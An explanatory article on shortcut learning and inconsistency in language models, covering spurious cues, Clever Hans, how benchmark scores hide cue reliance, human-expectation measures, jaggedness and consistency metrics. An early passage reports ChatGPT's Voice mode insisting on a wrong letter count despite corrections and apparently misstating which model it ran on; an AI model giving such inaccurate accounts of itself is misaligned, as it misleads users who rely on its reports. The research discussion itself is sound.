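# Why language models behave inconsistently, and how to tell whether spurious cues are the cause

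## Spurious cues, shortcut learning and what benchmark scores leave out

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a passage. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by choosing one token after another. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Recent scores are high. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 10 November 2026, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many academic disciplines, compared with 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures reported in IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*.

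Also in September, a video spread online in which ChatGPT's Voice mode counted three e's in the word "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the system spelled out the word, including all four e's, but kept answering three despite repeated corrections. The system also indicated, apparently incorrectly, that it ran on GPT-6. Landymore quotes an OpenAI employee's reply that Voice still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate to a stronger model but did not in this case. The video therefore does not show a model that scored 98% on research mathematics failing to count letters, though an ordinary user could not have known this.

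Failures of this sort suggest that a model with good scores may have learned something other than what the scores are supposed to measure. Shortcut learning is the most developed explanation of this kind. The failures could also have more ordinary causes, such as chance, an ambiguous question, or an ability the model lacks.

"Inconsistency" and "incoherence" describe a model's behaviour without naming its cause. An inconsistency is a change in a model's answer where a person would expect none, or no change where a person would expect one. For example, in Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, 42 of 53 models advised walking a short distance even when the errand was to wash the car. Incoherence is narrower and means that one model gives answers no single agent could sincerely hold together. A model that spells out four e's and then states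 there are three is incoherent, whatever anyone expected.

### How developers make a language model

Language models are trained in stages, and each stage can teach them the wrong patterns in its own way. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the network's internal numbers) to make the token that actually followed more probable. This objective does not distinguish patterns that make a continuation right from patterns that merely accompany right continuations, because both lower the error.

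Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with the kind of answers the developer wants. Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. If raters tend to like long or confident answers, training rewards length and confidence regardless of the quality of the content. The newest large component is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at problems whose results a program can verify, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If the program checks only the final result, training rewards an attempt that succeeded by luck as much as one that used a sound method.

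### Shortcuts, stars and a horse

A spurious cue is a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in the data seen so far but does not make that answer right. Shortcut learning means learning a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, so the rule works on data like the training data but fails where the cue no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account, and it brought together failures that researchers had mostly discussed under separate names.

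The smallest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the arrangement changed, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

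Geirhos and colleagues place this result within a series of progressively smaller sets of decision rules. Most possible rules do not fit even the training data. For example, "call it a star if any pixel is white" fails because moons contain white pixels too. Some rules fit the training pictures but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A smaller set also succeeds on new pictures from the same source (an independent and identically distributed test). This set includes both shortcuts and the intended rule. In the toy problem, it contains at least three rules: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Only a test that differs systematically from the training data can separate these rules, and it has to differ in the right respect. Randomising the objects' size would expose a rule that counts white pixels but not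 one based on location.

A weakness of the shortcut-learning account, as its proponents acknowledge, is that the intended rule depends on who is judging. People sort stars and moons by shape, but the network had no way to learn from the training pictures that shape was the intended rule, and location sorted those pictures equally well. Calling a rule a shortcut is therefore partly a statement about what somebody wanted the network to learn.

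Outside the laboratory, people can usually agree more easily on the rule a model should learn. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland fail to recognise them on a beach, because most cows in the training photographs stood on grass. Similarly, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data would remove such shortcuts, because many reflect real regularities. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so a larger set of photographs would show the same pattern.

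*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews cases in which language models relied on spurious cues in text. Some question-answering models learned where in a passage the answer tends to sit, or matched words between question and passage without working out what either meant. In language-inference tasks, models relied on negation words such as "never". For BERT-base, a small model by today's standards, accuracy on language tasks was more than 20% lower on tests that departed from the training data than on tests that resembled it. The review establishes that language models can learn shortcuts, but it mainly covers models with under a billion parameters (adjustable weights) that went through only pretraining and fine-tuning. Newer evidence is needed to judge how far the same holds after preference training and reinforcement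 learning.

Researchers often call reliance on spurious cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, claiming he could add, divide, tell the time and keep track of the calendar. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. In 1904, a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, concluded that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans could answer strangers, so the commission was right that von Osten was not cheating. But Hans needed to see a questioner who knew the answer. He answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. The questioner's posture and face grew tense as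 the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last tap, and Hans stopped when he saw this change.

Von Osten's exhibitions were in effect a benchmark in which the cue was always present. More questions of the same sort, however hard the arithmetic, would still have seemed to show that the horse could calculate.

### What a score of 90% can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half with each answer, and a particular word appears mostly in the questions whose answer is yes. Suppose also that this cue is reliable enough that predicting "yes" when the word is present and "no" when it is absent gives the right answer to 900 questions. A rule that uses only the cue then scores 90%, and would score about 90% on any new test drawn the same way. It would score 50% on a test where the cue is unrelated to the answer, and 10% on a test where the association is reversed,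 with the cue predicting the wrong answer to 900 of the 1,000 questions.

A second model that reads each question properly but gets one item in ten wrong, regardless of the cue, also scores 90%. So does a third model that follows the cue on half the items, chosen regardless of whether the cue is right, and reads properly on the other half.

| Model | Cue matches in 900 of 1,000 | Cue and label unrelated | Match reversed |
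|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the cue | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reads the question, slips on one item in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half and half | 90% | 70% | 50% |

If a model follows the cue on a share *s* of items and reads the question on the rest, its expected accuracy is *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *a*, where *m* is the share of items in which the cue matches the label and *a* is the model's accuracy when it reads the question. When *m* and *a* are both 0.9, expected accuracy is 0.9 for every value of *s*, so the score can't be used to tell how often the model follows the cue.

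A model that scores 98% cannot be relying on this cue alone, because the cue alone gives at most 90%. But it could still be relying on the cue for some items. A model that reads four items in five perfectly and follows the cue on the rest would score 98%, and its score would fall to 82% when the match reverses.

The original test can reveal the difference, but only to someone who already suspects the right word and splits the results by whether that cue matches the answer. The rule that uses only the cue gets all 900 matching items right and the other 100 wrong, while the careful reader gets about 90% right in both groups. The overall score hides this difference because it averages the two groups together. When the cue matches the answer on every item, as with the stars and moons, the test has no second group to compare.

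Testers of current models have no list of cues to check, so their evidence tends to be less conclusive than this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player must infer, when the previous record was 7.8%. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers the pattern consistent with training on genre-specific data, but adds that the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. The pattern suggests that the model's skill is narrower than its ARC-AGI-3 score implies, but does not identify any cue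 behind that score.

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to cues. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, whereas ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the same model with the organisation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that presents the task to the model and manages what it can carry over from one step to the next. The two scores come from different harnesses, and that difference, rather than a failed shortcut, explains the 37-point gap.

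Some newer benchmarks measure consistency. One is AA-AnalystAgent, a test built on real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five independent attempts. This standard is stricter than requiring one correct answer, and it exposes models that are right only occasionally. But it doesn't show whether a model is following a spurious cue. The cue is in the question on every attempt, so a model that follows it will be right all five times or wrong all five times.

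### Four kinds of evidence that a cue is at work

If scores cannot settle the matter, something else has to. Researchers draw on four kinds of evidence, and each leaves a different question open.

*The cue predicts the answers in the data.* Checking this requires only counting how often the word, the position or the hospital's metal token occurs with each label. A strong association shows that a shortcut was available, but not that any model used it, since the model may have learned the better rule. Counting also can't show that the cue is spurious, because features that make an answer right predict it too, and someone has to judge which is which. Outsiders seldom have the training data for the largest commercial models, so they count in a benchmark or a public collection of text and hope that it is similar enough.

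*Changing the cue changes the model's answer.* The tester edits the cue and leaves the rest of the input alone, ideally using a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the fact or cue under test. Unlike counting, this provides evidence about the model itself. Changing only one thing is difficult, however. Pfungst's blinders hid the questioner's posture, but they also hid everything else about the questioner. Some critics have held that he should also have given Hans false signals and led him reliably to wrong answers, which he never managed to do. Removing a cue and planting a misleading one are separate tests, and a convincing case includes both. In text, deleting a word can change the question's meaning, in which case a new answer may be appropriate. Du and colleagues also describe feature attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction.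 These methods can quickly identify candidates for editing, but estimating an edit's effect provides weaker evidence than making the edit. Even a clean result shows only that the model uses the cue on these inputs, not how it came to use it.

To test whether a model relies on a cue because of how often it matched the label in training, researchers can train two copies of the model that differ only in their data. The cue matches the label in 900 of 1,000 examples for one copy and in 500 for the other. If only the first copy follows the cue, the training frequency is a cause. This is the most direct evidence of how the reliance was learned, and the most expensive. It mostly comes from small models or from fine-tuning alone, and can't safely be generalised to large models, because Du and colleagues report that larger versions of the same architecture lose less accuracy on shifted tests than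 smaller ones. Changing how often the cue matches the label also means adding, dropping or rewriting examples, which may teach the model something else.

*A component inside the model carries the cue.* A component may be a single unit, a group of units or a direction in the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network processes an input. If researchers can read from the component whether the cue is present, the network has registered the cue, but it may not have used it for the answer in question. A more informative experiment is to switch the component off, or overwrite it, and check whether the answers change on items with the cue and stay the same on other items. Even then, other components may carry the same information and take over, which makes a real dependence look weak. The component may also have a legitimate use in other tasks. An image model needs some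 representation of grass to describe a meadow, so finding that representation doesn't show that the model uses grass to recognize cows. To test that, researchers have to remove the representation and check whether the model's answers about cows change.

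## Stating what people expect of the model

Whether a model's answers are inconsistent depends on what people expect, so a tester has to state that expectation first. The tester can compare the model's answer with the correct answer, the answer people give to the same question, or the answer people predict the model will give.

The three standards often agree, as they do for the number of e's in "seventeen", but they can differ on questions without a single correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, delayed payment, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's choice. GPT-4o's choices differed from both, but they were not errors,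 since people with different preferences can reasonably choose differently.

Testers need the correct answer to show that a cue causes a model to answer wrongly, and they need people's own answers to tell whether the model failed or the question is hard or badly worded. People's predictions of how a model will behave matter because people use them to decide which tasks to give it.

### When people choose the questions

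Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, built people's predictions into the measurement of performance. An ordinary benchmark score is a weighted sum, Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)). Here *x* is a question, *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, *t* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p*(*x*) is the question's share of the test. The weights are the same for every model. In everyday use, however, people decide what to ask, and what they have seen a model do affects that decision. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), the share of each question among those people choose to put to this particular model:

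deployed performance = Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

On this measure, a model can score lower than another even if it does at least as well on every question. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a weaker model can do only arithmetic. A stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but trusts the stronger one with all three topics after seeing it succeed at harder mathematics. With 100 questions per topic, the scores are as follows.

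| Model | Right answers out of all 300 | Questions the user asks | Score on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100 (33%) | 100, all arithmetic | 100% |
| Stronger | 200 (67%) | 300, on all three topics | 67% |

The stronger model still gives the user twice as many right answers. Whether the user is worse off with it depends on how much harm the wrong answers do. If a right answer adds 1 to a model's score and a wrong answer subtracts *c*, the weaker model scores 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100*c*, so the weaker model is better whenever *c* is greater than 1.

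The user wrongly assumed that anything able to do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, which is a safe assumption about people. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the way people infer, from a model's answer to one question, how it will do on another. To measure it, they asked survey participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model. Its questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions on academic and professional subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks meant to be difficult for language models).

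Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not lead participants to revise their estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements in all. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT distinguished them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a predictor given only whether the model's first answer was right. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern. For instance, BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

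Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models: Alpaca 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Llama 2 in three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B, where B means billions of parameters), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For 500 sampled pairs of questions, they scored each model's answer to the second question using *b*, the probability a person would give to that answer being right after seeing the model's answer to the first. A right answer earned *b* points and a wrong one earned *α*(1 − *b*), where *α* sets how much mistakes matter. A user relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), so the threshold is 50% when *α* = 1 and 99% when *α* = 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

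At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca the lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold they changed places, with 0.392 for Alpaca and 0.379 for GPT-4. The claim that larger models can do worse when mistakes are costly is based on this reversal, which is weak evidence. GPT-4 still led at a threshold of 90%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and scores of 0.38 and 0.39 mean that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Moreover, the values of *b* are BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The result supports the narrower conclusion that people would be no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models.

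The survey also contains examples of failed predictions. In one, some participants saw a correct answer to a question about which position a soccer player held after several swaps, and became more confident that the model would answer a nearly identical question correctly. Llama 2 70B answered the first question correctly but got the second wrong.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with newer models, although Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as they learned more about the technology. Two later experiments test related claims. A study by He and colleagues found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices resembled their own choices about as much as their predictions of other people's choices did. But they predicted other people's choices much more accurately, and participants with more experience of AI were no better at predicting GPT-4o's. Using these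 systems may therefore not be enough to correct people's expectations.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. Each of 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about $0.01 more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). However, the failures followed an obvious pattern, which participants may have learned. If so, people can cope with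 a tool that fails at easy tasks as long as they can tell which ones it will fail at.

### Why performance is uneven

Researchers call a model's performance jagged when it does well on tasks people find hard and badly on tasks people find easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. Shortcut learning could produce this pattern, since a cue that works in one kind of task may fail in another, but so could simple gaps in what a model has learned.

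In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) derives jagged performance from gaps in a system's knowledge alone. He places all tasks along a line and supposes that an AI system knows the right answer at points scattered randomly along it. Between two known points, the right answer drifts unpredictably (as a Brownian motion), and the system's best guess lies on a straight line between the two known answers. For a task *x* between known points *x*₁ and *x*₂, the expected squared error is (*x* − *x*₁)(*x*₂ − *x*)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Performance is therefore jagged even though the system makes the best possible use of what it knows and no cue misleads it.

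Gans illustrates the consequences for users with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The spans average 5 metres, but a person crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate at most 6 metres and cannot see where the supports are should stay off the bridge, even though the simple average is below that limit. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the weighted average to 3.4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Similarly, a larger model can make smaller errors overall and remain just as uneven.

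Gans does not test this theoretical argument on data from real models. The contrast between 5 and 6.8 metres also assumes a benchmark that counts every gap once, whatever its length. A benchmark that drew its questions the way users do would give 6.8 metres.

Whether a model's performance counts as jagged depends on what people find easy, so any measure of jaggedness needs a human baseline. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) proposes such a measure. It converts each of a model's scores into the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and caps extreme values, for instance at 3. The model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the converted scores. A model has an index of 0 if its converted scores are all equal, whether they are above or below the human average.

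Morris and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. It scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41%, which was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2% (the standard deviation was 22.8 points). Its index for the two tasks is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025 and 0.47 above it on ARC-AGI-1, and its index is 0.91.

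Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows how much the result depends on which people the model is compared with. The AIME average comes from competitors, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 average represents people in general. If the AIME average came from ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would be further above it, and the same model would count as more jagged.

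Another approach is to look for questions on which people agree and models fail. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) did this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or see. It tested 22 models from 2023 to 2025 on a benchmark of 8,513 multiple-choice items across 46 tasks. On most tasks, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human annotators agreed on the answer. On one group of tasks, though, the annotators agreed on more than 90% of the items while the models averaged between 30% and 80% accuracy. The gap was widest for tasks about what another person can perceive, where the annotators agreed on every item and the models averaged below 30%.

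Weak early models pull these averages down, but newer ones are uneven in the same way. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master relatively late, but only 62% on a task about the link between seeing something and knowing it, which they master earlier.

Each item has four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The median accuracy on the perception tasks was about 20%, which suggests that models may be drawn to particular wrong answers instead of guessing. A shared spurious cue could cause this, but so could a shared misunderstanding of the scenes, and accuracy figures don't show which. The human annotators were graduate students trained for the job, so their agreement does not show how untrained people would answer. The models had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

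### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

A comparison between models and people is fair only if both take the same test, and researchers can disagree about what counts as the same test. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether English sentences were grammatically correct. The models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two versions of GPT-3, and ChatGPT as of February 2023. The researchers asked about each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, ten times.

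The models' accuracy was 59%, 56% and 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They answered yes 75% of the time overall, and text-davinci-003 did so 89% of the time. Their answers also changed between repetitions. Dentella and colleagues counted oscillations, which are changes from one answer to the next, and deviations, which are appearances of the less frequent answer. Five yeses followed by five noes contain one oscillation and five deviations, while ten strictly alternating answers contain nine oscillations and the same number of deviations. The models averaged 1.84 deviations in ten answers.

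Text-davinci-003 was the most stable of the three, probably because it answered yes to nearly everything. Stability alone is therefore not evidence that a model is judging the sentence. Random variation did not explain the errors either, because when the researchers kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose to 85% and accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell. A general preference for yes does not depend on any feature of the sentence, so it is not a spurious cue in the sense used here.

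Dentella and colleagues tested 80 native English speakers on the same sentences. On the ungrammatical sentences, people were far more accurate than the models and changed their answers less often. On the grammatical ones, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or in how often answers changed.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that people and models had taken different tests. People pressed one of two keys, whereas the models answered freely and the researchers coded the replies. Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact instructions people had seen. The bias towards yes disappeared in all but text-davinci-002, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants. Both davinci models remained near chance.

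They also argued that asking a model about grammar tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means, as well as whether it has learned the grammar. To separate the two, they ignored the models' answers and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences in minimal pairs, which differ only in the grammatical feature under test. The davinci models gave the grammatical version the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight constructions. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, where the human participants were only 47.1% accurate. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more likely people were to accept it (correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 in absolute value).

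In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024), Leivada, Dentella and Günther replied that this comparison was unfair to people, who had judged sentences one at a time, whereas the models only had to rank two. They argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best possible cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the models' original answers. For 13 other models, the best cut-offs classified between 55% and 61% correctly. They also suggested that grammatical sentences might get higher probabilities just because they are more common in the training text.

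The lack of a cut-off is weak evidence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on how plausible its meaning is as well as on its grammar. "The ostrich audited the lighthouse" is grammatical, but it may well be less probable than "The dogs is barking". So no cut-off could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even for a model with perfect grammar. The two sentences in a minimal pair have the same meaning, so the difference in their probabilities should mostly reflect grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also largely supports Hu and colleagues' position.

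Hu and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on whether the models had learned English grammar. But users see answers, and the davinci models' answers were unreliable under either set of instructions, so Dentella and colleagues were right about how those models behaved. A model can have an ability that does not show in its answers, so anyone who reports an inconsistency should make clear whether the claim is about the answers or the ability.

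Leivada and colleagues also warn against assuming that a task which reveals an ability in people reveals the same ability in a model. Researchers who assume this rely on the human generalization function, just as ordinary users do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same risk for researchers who use language models to simulate human participants, because they may expect a model that matches people on one task to do so on related tasks. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) provides evidence that such expectations can fail. People who learned a new verb in active sentences extended it to passive ones even when they had no evidence of its meaning, while the language models relied more heavily on meaning to generalise.

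### Collecting a human baseline

People may also answer the same question differently the second time, or disagree with each other. Hu and colleagues point out that 43% of participants in Dentella and colleagues' study accepted adverb sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study had coded as ungrammatical. Some participants also accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, contrary to the coding. A model that disagrees with the coding on sentences like these does not violate an expectation that people share.

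A tester who wants a human baseline must first decide which people to ask. Morris and colleagues distinguish a representative sample of adults from a sample of experts, and note that calculators, search engines and other tools could change the results for both people and models. Ordinary adults are the natural choice for claims about questions everyone finds easy, while experts are more informative for claims about programming or medicine.

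Both sides should then get the same questions, instructions and permitted answers. Dentella and colleagues' procedure is a useful template for the rest. Each participant judged the ten sentences for one construction ten times each, in random order, so the researchers could measure how often individuals changed their answers. They mixed in two control sentences, "The new door is red" and "Red is new door the", five times each, and excluded a further 14 people who got any of these wrong. The median participant finished in about nine minutes.

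Even this procedure treated people and models differently. Excluding 14 of 94 people is a sensible guard against careless answers, but it makes people in general look more consistent than they are, so testers should report how many they exclude. Each participant also repeatedly saw grammatical and ungrammatical examples of a single construction and may have learned from the contrast, whereas the models got all eight constructions mixed together. People became more accurate and more stable over the repetitions, so testers should also report people's first answers separately.

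Researchers should measure people's predictions about a model separately, because these can differ from both the correct answer and people's own answers. Participants should make their predictions before they see the model's answer. Paying them a bonus for accuracy, as He and colleagues did, gives them a reason to think about the model instead of repeating what they would do themselves.

The baseline also affects how much of a model's inconsistency needs explaining. Suppose a model changes its answer on 20% of questions when the tester rewords them. If people change theirs on 2%, nearly all of the model's changes need explaining. If people change theirs on 15%, many of the rewordings may have altered the meaning, so the tester should check the questions before looking for a spurious cue.

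## Measuring inconsistency across wordings, related questions and settings

How often people change their own answers is one baseline for a model's inconsistency. A tester also needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. If a model changes its answer on 20% of questions when the tester rewords them, but on 18% when the tester repeats them word for word, the rewording has added almost no inconsistency.

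To measure inconsistency, a tester starts with a change to the prompt whose correct effect on the answer is known in advance. For example, replacing "originally aired" with "premiered" should not change the answer, while adding "not" to a yes-or-no question should change it in a known way. The tester applies the change to many questions, counts how often the answer behaves as it should, and compares the result with the model's answers to exact repeats of the original prompt.

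This comparison depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeats nearly always agree, but small effects can look large. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% in one wording and 49% in another will answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second every time. If it sampled its answers in proportion to those probabilities, the two wordings would get almost the same mix of answers.

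### Agreement between wordings

A common measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. A question in *n* wordings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five wordings make ten. Suppose a tester asks in five ways which network first broadcast *Seinfeld*, and the model answers NBC three times, ABC once and CBS once. Only the three pairs of NBC answers agree, so pairwise agreement is 30%. With four NBC answers and one ABC, six pairs agree, so a single differing answer lowers pairwise agreement from 100% to 60%.

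Suppose the tester repeats a single wording five times and again gets four NBC answers and one ABC. The repeats also agree on 60% of pairs, so there is no sign that wording matters. If all five repeats instead give NBC, wording is the more likely cause of the earlier ABC answer. Five answers to one question are too few to be sure, so testers average over many questions.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues applied this measure to BERT and similar early models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact and measured agreement on the 31 kinds that have a single right answer. BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right in their standard wording, but only 29.5% right in every wording. Its pairwise agreement was 61.1%. The researchers took each model's top-ranked answer, which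 doesn't vary between repeats, so random sampling can't explain the disagreement.

Models are inconsistent partly because they don't know some answers and have to guess, and different wordings may prompt different guesses. BERT-large's agreement across wordings was 65.2% on facts it got right in at least one wording, and 48.1% on facts it never got right. But high agreement doesn't show that a model knows the answers. A rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact has 100% agreement, but was right only 23.1% of the time.

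Changing only the layout of a prompt can also change a model's accuracy, though it should matter even less than changing the words. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B between formats with the same meaning, but typical differences were smaller. The prompts included a few worked examples, and neither adding more examples nor using a larger model removed the sensitivity. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so a benchmark that uses one fixed format can favour some models by accident. The paper's proposed remedy is to try a sample of plausible formats and report the range of scores.

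Some of that range may come from the scoring and not from the model. Suppose a model makes the same choices in two formats and is right on 80% of questions, but in one format it writes out the option's text instead of its letter a quarter of the time. A program that accepts only letters will score it at 80% in one format and 60% in the other. Elazar and colleagues avoided a similar problem by letting models choose only from a list of plausible answers. Otherwise a model might complete "*Homeland* originally aired on" with "TV", which is sensible English but doesn't name a network. Testers who find that format has a large effect should read a sample of the raw replies before they call it inconsistency.

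A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect of rewording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models compare 15 countries in pairs on six traits, asking, for example, which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. Paraphrasing the question significantly changed the choices of Llama-3.3-70B, a newer model than LLaMA-2 but not a leading one today, in 3 of 30 tests. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about the 5% expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. These questions mostly ask for opinions, so the result doesn't show that answers to factual questions have become equally stable.

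### Negation, order and a model's view of its own answers

Consistency can also be tested with different questions whose answers constrain each other. In a negation test, the tester asks whether a statement is true and whether its negation is true, and a coherent model answers yes to exactly one. Where the tester can read the model's probabilities, the two probabilities of a yes should add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 0.3 too high. Elazar and colleagues cite two studies from 2020, by Ettinger and by Kassner and Schütze, in which models tended to produce both a fact and its negation.

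A model might say yes to both a statement and its negation for at least two reasons. It may overlook the word "not", or it may lean towards yes in general, as text-davinci-003 did on grammar questions. Testing false statements and their negations too can distinguish these causes. A model that overlooks "not" will say no to both "London is the capital of France" and "London is not the capital of France", whereas a model that leans towards yes will tend to accept both.

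An order test swaps the position of two options. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee 90% of the time when tea comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Across both orders, it picks tea 70% of the time on average, and the effect of position is 40 percentage points. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model with neither a preference nor a bias towards the first option should give each label a probability of one half. In the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues, about 80% of decisions stayed the same after a swap. The others might reflect a bias towards one position or no preference, so some tests, such as the one in *Mind the Gap* (2026), let models answer "equal" or "depends".

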